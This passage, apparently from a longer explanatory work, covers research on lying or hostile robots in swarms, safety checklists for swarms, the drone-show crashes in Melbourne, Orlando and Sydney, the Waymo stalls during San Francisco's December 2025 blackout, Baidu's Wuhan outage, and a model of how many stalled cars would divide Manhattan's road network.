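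The 2023 paper gives the cut-off as 20 points, but simple arithmetic suggests that its results came from a cut-off closer to 10. Suppose that, in a swarm of 24, 15 honest robots each report 25 per cent and nine liars report zero. The first average is 15.6. The honest reports are 9.4 points away from it and the lies 15.6, so a cut-off of 10 rejects only the lies, whereas a cut-off of 20 accepts both. If ten of the 24 lie, the average drops to 14.6, the honest reports are 10.4 points away and a cut-off of 10 rejects them too. In this idealised case the filter fails when just over 40 per cent of the robots lie, which is fewer than it would take to put the ledger at risk.

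Zakir and colleagues focused mainly on open swarms, which robots can join or leave while the swarm is working. Robots from different owners might one day share a site this way, but an attacker could send in robots too. In their system, each robot uses its own test to list suspects, and the swarm expels any robot that appears on at least half the lists. Because the tests are private, a lying robot cannot look up the cut-off and stay just inside it. A newcomer may vote only after it has contributed a set number of valid estimates.

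Experiments compared letting newcomers vote after one valid estimate with making them wait until they had submitted ten. In the hardest test, 12 honest robots faced a stream of Byzantine newcomers, with two more arriving every time the swarm expelled a robot. When newcomers could vote after one estimate, they soon voted out the honest robots, and the swarm at times became entirely Byzantine. The ledger can also stall when too many honest robots have gone, which prevents further expulsions. When newcomers had to submit ten estimates, Byzantine robots still reached as much as 80 per cent of the swarm, but their share fell below a third by the end.

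The swarm recovered in the last 15 minutes, when no new Byzantine robots were arriving, so the test does not show that the swarm could survive a continuous attack. The swarm also expelled honest robots, especially when the liars were subtle. White tiles were clustered in parts of the arena, so two honest robots that had explored different parts could disagree sharply. Zakir and colleagues ran each simulation ten times, but ran the demonstration with eight real robots only once per setting.

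A robot can also mislead others by where it goes. *Discovering Antagonists in Networks of Systems* (Wenger, Eberhard and Ebel, 2025) studies robots that spread out to keep watch over an area. Each robot covers the part of the area that is nearer to it than to any other robot, and moves towards the middle of that part. A hostile robot can exploit this by driving to a spot it wants to hide. The others move away to cover the rest, leaving no honest robot to watch that spot. In most versions of this trick, the hostile robot reports its position truthfully, because the others won't move away unless they have its position.

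Wenger and colleagues trained a neural network only on simulations of normal behaviour, so it needed no examples of attacks. The network estimates how likely a normal robot would be to make each movement, given the shape of the area and the positions of the other robots. If a robot's movements are too unlikely on average, the system flags it. They wrote five hostile strategies to test the system, from driving straight to the target to reporting false positions along the way. The system caught at least 80 per cent of the robots using each strategy and wrongly flagged fewer than 5 per cent of normal ones.

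A false-alarm rate of 5 per cent is still a problem if the swarm expels every robot it flags. In a group of 20 with one hostile robot, the system would wrongly flag about one honest robot per run. Every test had only one hostile robot, so the results do not cover several hostile robots working together. The system did slightly worse with three to five real robots, and it missed some that lied about their position because the area was too small for the lie to look like a big jump.

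### How engineers try to show that a swarm is safe

No single test covers anchored robots, lying robots and well-behaved intruders, so some researchers have proposed ways to review a whole design. Hunt and Hauert (2020), in *A checklist for safe robot swarms*, list ten questions for engineers to answer before a swarm leaves the laboratory. The first four are whether the use is ethical, whether it is legal, whether investigators could analyse a failure and whether users can step in to prevent unwanted behaviour. The other six cover physical harm, unsafe behaviour and security, each for a single robot and again for the swarm, because a robot that is harmless alone may be dangerous in a group.

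Hunt and Hauert apply the questions to 100 imaginary "bubblebots", small robots that float in a harbour and light up to show pollution. A bubblebot that lost power, a sensor or its motors would switch itself off. For the e-pucks, this rule would have turned the worst kind of failure into the mildest, if the robot noticed the fault. Each bubblebot would carry a signature to distinguish it from outsiders, and recordings of what the robots sensed and did would help investigators after an accident.

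To stop the swarm, an operator on the harbourside would broadcast a message that passes through the group, and the robots would gather in one area for collection. In answer to a later question on the checklist, Hunt and Hauert warn that the robots could damage boats or the harbour if they all accumulated in one place, and propose safeguards against dense crowding. Those safeguards might keep the robots from gathering when ordered to, but letting the stop command override them could cause the damage they were meant to prevent. The checklist draws out both answers but leaves engineers to resolve the conflict.

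AERoS, a process that Dhaminda Abeywickrama and colleagues published in 2023, adapts existing guidance for machine-learning systems to the emergent behaviour of swarms. It takes engineers from safety requirements through to testing and deployment. The paper's example is a swarm that runs a public cloakroom. Engineers who follow the process produce an assurance case, a structured argument that links each claim about safety to the evidence for it. An outsider can find the weak step in such an argument, which is much harder with a bare statement that the swarm passed its tests.

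When Bjerknes and Winfield disabled the motors of one e-puck robot out of ten, the group recovered in every run. Tests on a small swarm may not hold for a large one, though, and formal verification soon becomes unmanageable as robots are added. Hunt and Hauert recommend formal verification or thorough testing for critical behaviour, but neither can prove that engineers have thought of every way the robots might fail or every strategy an attacker might use. Hunt and Hauert say their own example is not exhaustive.

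## Drone light shows that fell from the sky: Melbourne, Orlando and Sydney

In a drone light show, hundreds of small aircraft fly at night and form pictures with coloured lights. Crowds often watch from nearby, so operators need stop commands and failsafes that work outside a laboratory. Three shows went badly wrong between 2023 and 2026. One in Melbourne lost 427 of its 500 drones, one in Orlando seriously injured a child, and one in Sydney lost 89 of about 1,000.

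The Melbourne accident, on 14 July 2023, is the best documented. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), which investigates accidents but does not assign blame, published its final report as *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025). Its investigators had a recording of the pilot's laptop screen and the conversations that the laptop's microphone picked up.

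### Five hundred drones and one laptop

The operator, the Australian Traffic Network, had planned a ten-minute display over Victoria Harbour to accompany a match at a nearby stadium. The drones were Damoda Newton V2.2s, each 36 centimetres square and weighing 725 grams. Before take-off, the pilots loaded each drone with its own flight path, a list of positions to reach at set times. The drones followed these paths independently, at times only about 1.5 metres apart.

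The drones were really a fleet, although the ATSB calls them a swarm. They had no sensors for avoiding one another, so they avoided collisions only if each was in the right place at the right time. Unlike the e-puck robots, which could drive round a broken neighbour, these drones would fly straight into one.

Ordinary satellite positioning can be wrong by several metres, which is more than the gap between two drones. A receiver at a fixed point nearby therefore supplied corrections that reduced the error to centimetres. A Wi-Fi network connected all the drones to one laptop, where the pilot in command could see error messages and send commands to one, several or all of the drones.

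### Three minutes over the harbour

The pilot gave the launch command at 18:30:15. After a ten-second countdown, the drones began rising into ten layers of 50 above the wharf. Fifteen seconds after the first drone took off, the laptop showed out-of-position errors for 45 of them, and another 78 followed over the next half-minute. At 18:31:05 the pilot warned people nearby that drones might fall on them.

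The fleet did not need anyone's approval to continue, and at 18:31:11 it began moving out over the water as programmed. Within 30 seconds, more than half the drones had errors. Drones in the upper layers dropped into the lower ones and collided. The copilot said to pause the show.

At 18:31:43 the pilot tried to make the drones loiter (hold their position) but had not selected any drones. A second attempt five seconds later reached every drone still connected to the laptop. By then more than a minute had passed since the first errors.

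The pilot noticed one drone flying away from the rest. Within about half a minute, the copilot had taken control of it with a hand-held controller and switched off its motors on the pilot's orders. Then, between 18:32:30 and 18:32:50, the laptop lost contact with almost 400 drones. The copilot asked whether they could land them. The pilot answered that the drones were offline, so they could not select them and send a command.

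Seven of the drones that were still connected were trying to continue the show, and the pilot ordered them home. A few minutes later the pilot had the copilot point the Wi-Fi equipment towards the show area to try to reach more drones. The last working drone returned almost ten minutes after the launch command. Nobody was injured, but 427 drones had gone into the harbour, and divers recovered only 236.

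### Why holding position did not save the drones

The manufacturer's wind limit for the drones was 8 metres a second, or 29 kilometres an hour. The wind passed that limit soon after take-off and reached 18.5 metres a second as the fleet moved into the show area. The force of wind rises roughly with the square of its speed, so the drones faced more than five times the force at the limit.

A drone with four propellers stays in place in a wind by leaning into it, so that part of its thrust pushes against the wind and the rest holds it up. Flight logs showed motors at full power and drones leaning at up to 53 degrees. At that angle, only about 60 per cent of the thrust points upwards (cos 53° ≈ 0.60), so a drone would need about two-thirds more thrust than in still air to keep its height. Motors already at full power could not provide it.

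The drones were ordered to loiter, which meant holding their height and position, but they were already failing to do that. Damoda, the manufacturer, concluded that most of them received the order but could not produce enough lift to stay up, and sank slowly into the water. Damoda had an interest in blaming the wind, and its flight logs came only from drones that had stayed dry. But the wind readings on the laptop and the security camera footage fit its explanation.

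The ATSB's report gives two different accounts of the last moments. In one passage, most of the drones were in a failsafe mode and trying to land in the water. In another, based on the screen recording, most were still in loiter mode when the laptop lost contact. Both may be right. Australia's aviation regulator had required the drones to have a failsafe for a lost data link, so some may have switched to it after losing contact, when the laptop could no longer show the change.

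Loitering was one of several responses available, and each depended on conditions that the accident removed.

| Response | What starts it | What the drone does | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loiter | A command from the pilot | Holds its position and height until it gets another command | The wind is too strong to hold against |
| Return to launch | The pilot, a low battery or crossing the boundary of the show | Flies back to the launch site | Drones without collision sensors hit one another if many return at once |
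| Land | The pilot or the drone's own software | Comes down directly below its current position | There is water, or a person, underneath |
| Motor shutdown | The pilot's kill switch, or staying outside the boundary | Falls | The pilot can't control where it lands |

Ordering all the drones to return at once would probably have caused more collisions, and ordering them all to land after the fleet had left the wharf would have put every drone in the water. The best time to stop was therefore before the fleet moved. The operator has since added several points in the launch sequence where the pilot must decide whether to continue.

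The emergency procedures were also designed for drones failing one at a time. If a drone's autopilot failed, the pilot was to order it back, fly it back manually if that did not work, and land it in the water as a last resort. The pilot had never seen more than one autopilot failure at once, but that evening ten failed in less than half a minute.

### A wind reading in the corner of the screen

Throughout the flight, the laptop displayed the wind speed in the top right-hand corner of the screen, but neither pilot knew it was there. The software calculated the figure from how far the drones were leaning, how fast their motors were turning and how far they were from their planned positions. The pilot in command learned of it only when a colleague pointed it out while they were going over the accident.

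Damoda had added the reading in a new version of the software, which the company received with 500 extra drones about three months before the accident. The pilots got no formal training on this version. They tried it out themselves, and the company had no way of checking that each had found every important feature. Both pilots told the ATSB that they would have ended the show if they had seen the wind go over the limit.

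When it did, the software gave no sound, flash or other alert. The ATSB lists this as a factor that increased the risk, but not as a cause of the accident, because it could not tell whether an alert would have made sense to pilots who didn't know about the reading. That conclusion is cautious, since pilots would have understood an alert that named the wind speed and the limit, and the software already used pop-up messages to report that a command had not reached the drones. Damoda said a wind alert was technically possible and under consideration, but did not commit to adding one, so the ATSB formally recommended it.

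The software also reported a widespread problem as many small ones. It sorted errors into three colour-coded groups, with red for those that needed immediate action. A drone more than 0.8 metres from its planned position got a blue error, which pilots only had to monitor unless the drone kept drifting further. That is reasonable for a single drone, but at the peak 397 drones had this error at the same time, which pointed to a common cause. The copilot noticed more than 50 such errors before the fleet left the wharf, but neither pilot connected them with the wind.

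### Why the pilot launched

The evening before the show, the pilots had meant to test the show program with ten drones. The wind was well above the limit, so they only let the drones hover briefly at 10 metres. The forecast for Essendon Airport, about 11 kilometres away, was for a wind of about 9 metres a second on the evening of the show, with gusts of about 14.

Thirteen minutes before launch, a hand-held meter on the wharf showed a wind speed of 7 metres a second, just under the limit. The pilot said it would probably be windier at the height where the drones would fly. The copilot replied that they only had to get the drones off the ground and over the dock. Nobody measured the wind again, although the operator's checklist called for a reading, "if the pilot has capacity", every five minutes in the half-hour before a show.

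The pilot had little attention to spare. A boat with a 15-metre mast was next to the launch site, so the pilot had to move the flight paths to clear it, using a software feature for the first time. A colleague who had agreed to help by phone called back eight minutes late. Moving the show took 18 of the pilot's last 30 minutes. The ATSB estimated that someone who knew the feature and the site could have done it in about five minutes.

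Under the company's wind plan, pilots could also send up a single drone to test conditions in the show area, and the ATSB thinks it highly likely that such a flight would have revealed the problem. But the company had introduced this option only five weeks earlier, in a document attached to the event plan, and had not added it to the crews' checklists. Neither pilot knew that the document was attached.

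Under the company's procedures, the copilot should have dealt with the client and the support crew, leaving the pilot to concentrate on the flight. But the copilot had flown only one show in the previous six months and felt "rusty", so the pilot did much of this work too. The copilot was also the company's chief remote pilot, and so outranked the pilot in the company, although the pilot was in command of the flight. The copilot said several times that conditions were suitable.

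The harbour authority had closed the water for 15 minutes from 18:30 and had refused a request for a later slot, so the pilot had to launch on time or cancel. The client was waiting for an answer. The company's new chief executive had travelled to see the show, and the company had never cancelled one because of wind. The ATSB found that workload and pressure contributed to the decision to launch. As the last item on the checklist, the copilot asked how confident the pilot was. "Terrified", the pilot replied, perhaps jokingly. The copilot said that the wind had died down, and about a minute later the pilot launched.

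The company now has two regulator-approved pilots at every show, tests the wind with a single drone before launch and limits interruptions during the final preparations. The second approved pilot may help most if they can challenge decisions as well as share the work, because on the night of the accident the more senior of the two pilots was encouraging the launch.

The ATSB also suggested that the pilots may have accepted more risk because the drones carried no passengers and a bad decision seemed likely to cost money rather than lives. But moving the show had raised its highest point to 126 metres, above the 120 metres allowed, and a public jetty was only 47 to 54 metres from the boundary, when the rules required at least 70 metres at the maximum permitted height. The ATSB calculated that bystanders needed to be more than 100 metres away to be protected in wind of twice the limit.

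### A misplaced boundary in Orlando

Mistakes in setting up a show had worse consequences in Orlando, Florida, on 21 December 2024. The company Sky Elements had prepared 500 drones for a holiday show over Lake Eola, and the wind was light. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the United States, described what happened in its *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*.

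At first about five drones failed to accept the launch data, and the crew did not have all 500 on the network until about five minutes before the show. They restarted the fleet, removed two drones that still had problems and launched. The layers of drones rose unevenly because the crew had not sent the file with the final flight paths. As the drones moved to form their first picture, some collided and fell. One flew towards the audience and struck a seven-year-old boy in the face and chest.

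The NTSB published its final report on 15 September 2026. According to FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026), the show was 59 feet (18 metres) out of place and closer to the spectators as a result. The pilot had not updated the geofence, the virtual boundary that drones are not supposed to cross. WFTV's *NTSB* (2026) traces the problem to an incorrect centre point in the show software. The preliminary report had described the misalignment as a rotation of 7 degrees and found the boundary set at 5 metres instead of the company's standard 1 metre.

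A geofence protects spectators only if it is in the right place, because a drone heading for the crowd does not trigger it until it reaches the boundary. An out-of-control drone may then be unable to turn back, and it will keep moving even if its motors are switched off. The drone that hit the boy climbed to about 42 metres, hovered briefly and then came down, reaching 106 kilometres an hour before it crossed the boundary. At that speed, a drone covers 18 metres in about 0.6 seconds. The drone was still travelling at about 72 kilometres an hour when it hit him, and he needed open-heart surgery.

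The pilot lost control of 43 drones but let the others finish the show. According to the NTSB, the pilot judged this safer for the audience than pausing, given the steps a pause involved, the need to recover drones from the air and the paths they were due to fly. The remaining drones landed without further trouble, but this does not prove that a pause would have been more dangerous. A pause might have come too late for the boy, since the drone that hit him was in the air for less than a minute. The pilot had a better opportunity to intervene at take-off, when the layers were visibly uneven and the collisions had not yet begun.

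This pilot had done about 300 shows in three years. The pilot told investigators that another five or ten minutes and one more run through the checklist might have prevented the accident. Sky Elements accepted the findings and said that its crew had not followed company procedures that night. According to FOX 35 Orlando, the company now requires two certified pilots at every show, signed checklists and an independent check of the settings. It has also enlarged its safety zones and locked the flight settings.

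### Conflicting accounts from Sydney

Some of the roughly 1,000 drones over Cockle Bay began to fall at the start of a 7.30 pm show for the Vivid Sydney festival on 25 May 2026. Cove (2026), in *Vivid Sydney drone shows cancelled after Cockle Bay crash*, reports that 83 landed in the water and six on land or structures, including a bridge. They injured nobody. Investigators have not yet published findings, so the available accounts come from the operator, the organisers and spectators.

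The operator, Skymagic, blamed an "unforeseen change" in radio frequency after take-off. In a statement quoted in Bored Panda's *Sydney Drone Show Disaster Caught On Video*, it said the change had made the drones' positions less accurate and that some had responded with failsafe landings. The pilots then sent a stop command, which held the fleet still in the air. After checking that it was stable, they ordered the unaffected drones to return. Skymagic later spoke of outside interference but did not identify the source.

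If this account is right, the failsafe put many of the drones in the harbour. That may still have been safer, because a drone without an accurate position can't reliably hold its place and could hit others on its way back. Coming straight down carries less risk as long as nobody is underneath. The stop command worked for most of the fleet because those drones had accurate positions and enough power to hold them. Sydney's failing drones, by Skymagic's account, lacked only the accurate positions, while Melbourne's had those but not enough power.

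Skymagic's pilots also brought back roughly 900 drones with a return command. The ATSB's Melbourne report describes a mass return as likely to cause many collisions, but that report is about Damoda's system. Skymagic's may work differently, for example by bringing drones back in an order that keeps them apart.

Some of what witnesses saw fits the operator's account. Man of Many's *RIP to the 89 Vivid Drones That Plunged Into Sydney Harbour* cites an anonymous online post in which someone described the drones flashing in several colours, freezing for several minutes and then trying to return. The drones could have been responding to the stop command and then the return command, although such a post is weak evidence.

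Other witnesses disagreed with the operator and the organisers about how close the drones came to people. Skymagic, the operator, said no drone had crossed the safety boundary, and the festival said that, as far as it knew, none had landed outside the exclusion zone. But a witness quoted in Australian Aviation's *Earth-Bound* heard drones smash onto the wharf and said some fell within metres of people he was with. He thought they were well outside their flying zones. He couldn't see the virtual boundary from the ground, so he may have been wrong about the zones but right about the distance. If so, the important question is why people were so close to a place where drones were allowed to fall.

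It is also unclear whether anyone deliberately interfered with the show. The day after the accident, Skymagic's head of operations said the company did not suspect foul play but was still looking into every possibility. The head of the state tourism agency said there had been no deliberate interference. Neither explained publicly how they could tell.

In Melbourne, investigators were able to check whether someone had interfered with the drones. The ATSB ruled out false satellite signals, which can mislead a drone about its position, because the positions on the laptop matched those on the security cameras. It also found no commands or mode changes from any source other than the pilot or the drones' own software. The ATSB (2026) is also examining video and flight data from Sydney, and expects to finish its report in the last quarter of 2026. The festival replaced its remaining drone shows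 with fireworks.

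## Robotaxis that stopped together in a city

A robotaxi is a taxi with no human driver. When its software is unsure what to do, it usually stops and asks a person for help over a mobile network. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco led so many robotaxis to ask for help at once that the people answering could not keep up. The cars belonged to Waymo, a company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. They waited at junctions and in traffic lanes, holding up buses, fire crews and an ambulance.

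The cars in Waymo's fleet run the same software and depend on the same remote staff, but each car navigates traffic separately.

### A city without traffic lights

The power cut followed a fire at a Pacific Gas and Electric substation. Fortune reported that 130,000 homes and businesses lost power, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city. Many traffic lights went dark.

A Waymo car treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, an American junction where all drivers stop and take turns to cross. Sometimes it also requests confirmation that it can go from a remote assistant, who does not drive the car, and waits for the reply. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that the assistant sends advice about the safest action, and the car then normally proceeds. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reported that the company's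 cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in confirmation requests had created a backlog and delayed the replies.

Most of the timeline comes from two filings with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates paid rides in driverless cars. Waymo (2026) submitted one, and the city's transport agency (SFMTA) wrote the other, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), with the fire, police and emergency management departments.

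| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Noon | Waymo detects the first dark signals |
| 2.18 pm | Firefighters set off for the substation, where they have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| 3 pm | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| 5 pm | Confirmation requests rise far above the usual number |
| 5.14 pm | An ambulance sets off, meets a stalled Waymo car and arrives 40 minutes late |
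| 5.32 pm | Firefighters set off for a fire near Grant Avenue, where a Waymo car blocks one of their units |
| 5.55 pm | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives more reports of problem cars than at any other time that day |

The firefighters at the substation found a car in their way more than two and a half hours before the requests surged, so the backlog does not explain that incident.

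Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. By the regulator's definition, a car in such a stop could not continue without outside help, but in over 96 per cent of cases the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the rest, at least 63 according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. SFCTA's summary also reports that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that is the number of stops, and many cars stopped more than once.

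Waymo cautioned that some of these stops were unrelated to dark signals, because the count includes cars held up by congestion or other drivers. The count is also a poor measure of the disruption, because a two-minute stop counts the same as a 40-minute one. Waymo has not published how long the stops lasted or where they happened. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo's representative told the regulator on 9 January that the total number of stops was a trade secret. Waymo released it three weeks later.

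### How a backlog forms

Staff can quickly fall behind, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 1,000 cars each ask for help once every 10 minutes, which makes 100 requests a minute. If 50 staff each answer one request a minute, the backlog grows by 50 requests every minute.

That rate falls as the queue grows, because a car that is already waiting sends no new requests. The backlog levels off when half the fleet is stopped. The other 500 cars then send 50 requests a minute, which is as many as the staff can answer, and each car waits about 10 minutes for its reply. If each car had sent a request only once every 25 minutes, the fleet would have sent 40 a minute, and the same staff would have kept up with little delay. A fleet can therefore seem well staffed for hours and then, after a moderate rise in requests, have hundreds of cars waiting.

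This is roughly what happened in San Francisco. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, told a city hearing in March 2026 that the cars had coped with the early part of the blackout. According to The Voice of San Francisco, he said that as the cars met more junctions without working traffic lights towards evening, their requests for help increasingly overloaded the system. The hearing also established that Waymo had about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. Its fleet had more than 2,500 cars in December, so even with every assistant on duty, there would have been only one for about every 36 cars. That may be plenty on an ordinary day, when few cars need help at the same time.

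Before Waymo published its explanation, several experts suspected that the blackout had cut the mobile network. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, an analysis for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Bryant Walker Smith also considered that the cars' software might have rejected the assistants' advice, or that Waymo might have had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests. Waymo's account of a backlog fits a poor system, but it also fits a shortage of staff. A complete loss of the network would have been worse, because extra assistants could not have helped cars they could not reach.

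### When stopping is the wrong response

A single car is usually right to stop at a confusing junction, because driving on might cause a crash, while waiting briefly delays other drivers, who can often go round. But each additional stopped car leaves less room to pass. One resident told Fortune that five Waymo cars were crowding the junction outside his home and that his own driver had to swerve between them. The safety of stopping, like that of a drone's failsafe landing, depends on where the machine is and how many others are doing the same.

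Stopped robotaxis can also trap one another. If car A is waiting behind car B and both have asked for help, an assistant who answers A first spends time that could have freed B, and A still cannot move. Smith pointed out that some cars may have to move before others can, which is hard to arrange if the operator treats each car as independent. An operator that treated the cars as one system could look at the whole junction and answer the car at the front first.

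Smith also questioned whether a stop in a live traffic lane should count as safe. Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the state a self-driving car should reach when it cannot continue, and he wants the industry standard to set a minimum for what qualifies. He says a car that simply pauses in traffic where a human driver would not arguably belongs in a lower category of automation than robotaxi companies claim.

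Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in self-driving car safety, called the event an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not deal with so many cars needing help at once. He told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and said the company should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began.

Waymo gave the hearing two reasons for not suspending service sooner. It wanted riders already on trips to reach their destinations, and the utility's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic. The first reason does not explain why it kept taking new passengers. An earlier suspension would not have cleared the streets immediately, since the cars would still have had to cross dark junctions to return to their depots, but they would have set off when fewer of them were waiting for an answer.

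### Who could move the cars

Most of the machines described so far are hard to stop, but these cars had stopped by themselves, and the city needed somebody to move them. Waymo suspended new rides at 5.55 pm, but this could not free a car that was waiting for a reply or boxed in by other traffic.

Emergency dispatchers had a special Waymo telephone line for such cases. SFMTA's filing records 31 calls to it that afternoon and evening, totaling two hours and 36 minutes. Dispatchers probably spent most of that time on hold, including most of one 53-minute call. They had also sent an electronic message asking companies to keep their cars away from the fire near Grant Avenue. Twenty-one minutes later, a dispatcher was still on hold, trying to get a car moved from the street. The mayor eventually called Waymo's chief executive and asked the company to take its cars off the road.

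Firefighters and police officers can sometimes move a robotaxi themselves. They first try hand signals, then speak to the company through the car's external speaker. If the company can't move the car remotely, it may release the controls to them. This takes them away from the emergency. The city recorded at least four incidents in which its staff moved cars, while Waymo knew of two. SFMTA believes even its own figures are too low, because workers put the emergency before paperwork.

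Waymo cars blocked vehicles run by Muni, the city's public transport service, at least seven times, once for 41 minutes. In all, the city counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It acknowledged that it could not fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout.

### What changed afterwards

Waymo has tried to reduce the number of requests. Its staff can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more information about the dark signals they meet. Jain said that cars in such a region do not need to contact an assistant (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). An internal alert also warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so they can act sooner.

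This should prevent the same backlog, but it also removes a human check. If the software misjudges a certain kind of dark junction, every car in the region could make the same mistake, a common-mode failure. The 7,000 successful crossings are encouraging, but Waymo has not reported how many of them a person confirmed.

Cars have since blocked streets for reasons that a blackout setting cannot fix. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reported that cars idling in holiday gridlock in July ran out of battery and blocked traffic for hours. In November, Waymo suspended service in the city after cars stopped at flooded streets, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). Days later, Waymo recalled its robotaxis over problems with closed motorway lanes and junctions where a person directs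 the traffic, according to Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. Police had also directed traffic at junctions during the blackout.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether robotaxis are safe enough for public roads, and the CPUC oversees the passenger service. Cities cannot license or ban robotaxis. San Francisco asked the state to require emergency plans that grow with fleet size, joint exercises with city staff, and data on where cars stop and for how long. Koopman and Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to the federal road safety agency, had already proposed extra permits for large fleets, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*.

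In April 2026 the California DMV adopted new rules, which it summarised in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Companies must answer calls from emergency workers within 30 seconds. Local emergency officials can close an area to driverless cars, and companies then have two minutes to direct their cars to leave. Companies must also report cars that become immobilised. The DMV can limit the size of a fleet when public safety requires it. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert.

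The two-minute rule gives officials something close to a stop command for part of a city, but the two minutes are the company's deadline for sending the order to its cars. A car that is boxed in or has a flat battery cannot carry out the order.

The CPUC allowed Waymo to expand into more of Northern and Southern California on 14 August. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) shows that the commission's staff first asked how the company would protect riders during major disruptions. San Diego's public transport agency had objected to the expansion, arguing that the blackout showed stalled cars could block its buses and trams. The staff rejected the objection because road safety was a matter for the DMV, which had approved the larger area in November 2025, a month before the blackout.

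### A hundred cars in Wuhan

A larger share of a fleet may have stopped at once in Wuhan, in central China, on the evening of 31 March 2026. At least 100 robotaxis run by Apollo Go, part of the technology company Baidu, stopped on the city's roads. Reuters (2026) took that number from a traffic police officer in a video. In their official statement, police gave no total and blamed a "system failure". The first calls reached police at 8.57 pm, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026).

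The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) describes some cars stopped in the middle lanes of ring roads while traffic passed on both sides. Police reported no injuries. The doors could be opened, but some passengers hesitated to get out because of the heavy traffic, according to GDN Online's version of the Reuters report. One passenger pressed the emergency button several times and was cut off each time, according to the Chinese news report *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (凤凰网科技, 2026). It took more than 20 calls to reach customer service. As in San Francisco, a failure affecting many cars also made it hard to reach anyone who could help.

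The cause remains uncertain. Jiemian News' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* quotes an automated message in one car that gave the cause as a "network issue", and a professor at Tongji University who suspected a breakdown in communication. 凤凰网科技 reported a fault in the company's cloud system. If either explanation is right, the cars lost something they all depended on, whereas in San Francisco the remote assistants were still working but had too many requests.

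China's regulators responded more forcefully than California's. They stopped issuing new robotaxi licences nationwide and suspended Baidu's service in Wuhan, according to unnamed officials and insiders cited in The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. Regulators began issuing licences again after a national safety review ended in late June, The Straits Times reported in July in *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). By then, neither Baidu nor the government had publicly explained the failure. In early August, Apollo Go was reportedly taking passengers again in three Wuhan districts.

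### How many stalled cars would divide Manhattan

In *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles* (*Physical Review E*, 2019), Vivek, Yanni and colleagues calculated how many stalled cars it would take to break Manhattan's road network into pieces. They assumed that hackers disable many internet-connected cars at once, but the calculation begins after the cars have stopped, so it could also describe a software fault. No real event on that scale exists to test the model against.

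They began by simulating traffic on a three-lane road and halting randomly chosen cars. All traffic stopped in about 85 per cent of the simulations, but this figure is not a forecast, because the simulations ranged from no cars disabled to all of them. Whether traffic stopped depended on the number of stalled cars per kilometre and hardly at all on how many others were still moving. It stopped completely when stalled cars happened to line up across every lane, too close together for another car to weave between them.

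For a road of length L with ℓ lanes and ρ stalled cars per kilometre in each lane, the probability of such a barrier is

P = 1 − [1 − (s/L)^(ℓ−1) · (2 − s/L)^(ℓ−1)]^((L·ρ)^ℓ),

where s is 14 metres, twice the space one car takes up in dense traffic. Take a two-lane road one kilometre long, with six stalled cars in each lane. Any particular pair, one from each lane, has only a 2.8 per cent chance of blocking the road. But there are 36 such pairs, so the chance that at least one of them does is about 64 per cent. With 12 stalled cars in each lane there are 144 pairs, and the chance rises to 98 per cent. A third lane makes a big difference: with six stalled cars in each of three lanes, the chance is about 15 per cent.

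The formula closely matched the simulations and also worked with the recorded positions of real drivers on American roads. Vivek and colleagues then applied it to a map of Manhattan, blocking roads at random with a probability based on each road's length and number of lanes. They looked for the largest group of junctions that drivers could still travel between.

The network broke up at about 13 stalled cars per kilometre of lane, its percolation threshold, when the largest group of connected roads had shrunk until the second largest was of similar size. That is about 10 per cent of the cars that would fit on Manhattan's roads bumper to bumper, or about 30 per cent of the cars on the road in moderate traffic. At 20 per kilometre, almost every road was blocked. With fewer than about 2,500 stalled cars in total, more than 95 per cent of the network stayed open, but in one run 2,500 cars blocked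 over 70 per cent of the roads in the neighbourhood just south of Central Park.

The model assumes that the cars stop at random positions and that nobody tows or pushes them away. It also exaggerates the effect of a few stalled cars. For a single-lane road, the formula gives a 100 per cent chance of a blockage whenever ρ is above zero, so in the model a handful of stalled cars anywhere in Manhattan closes every single-lane street there.

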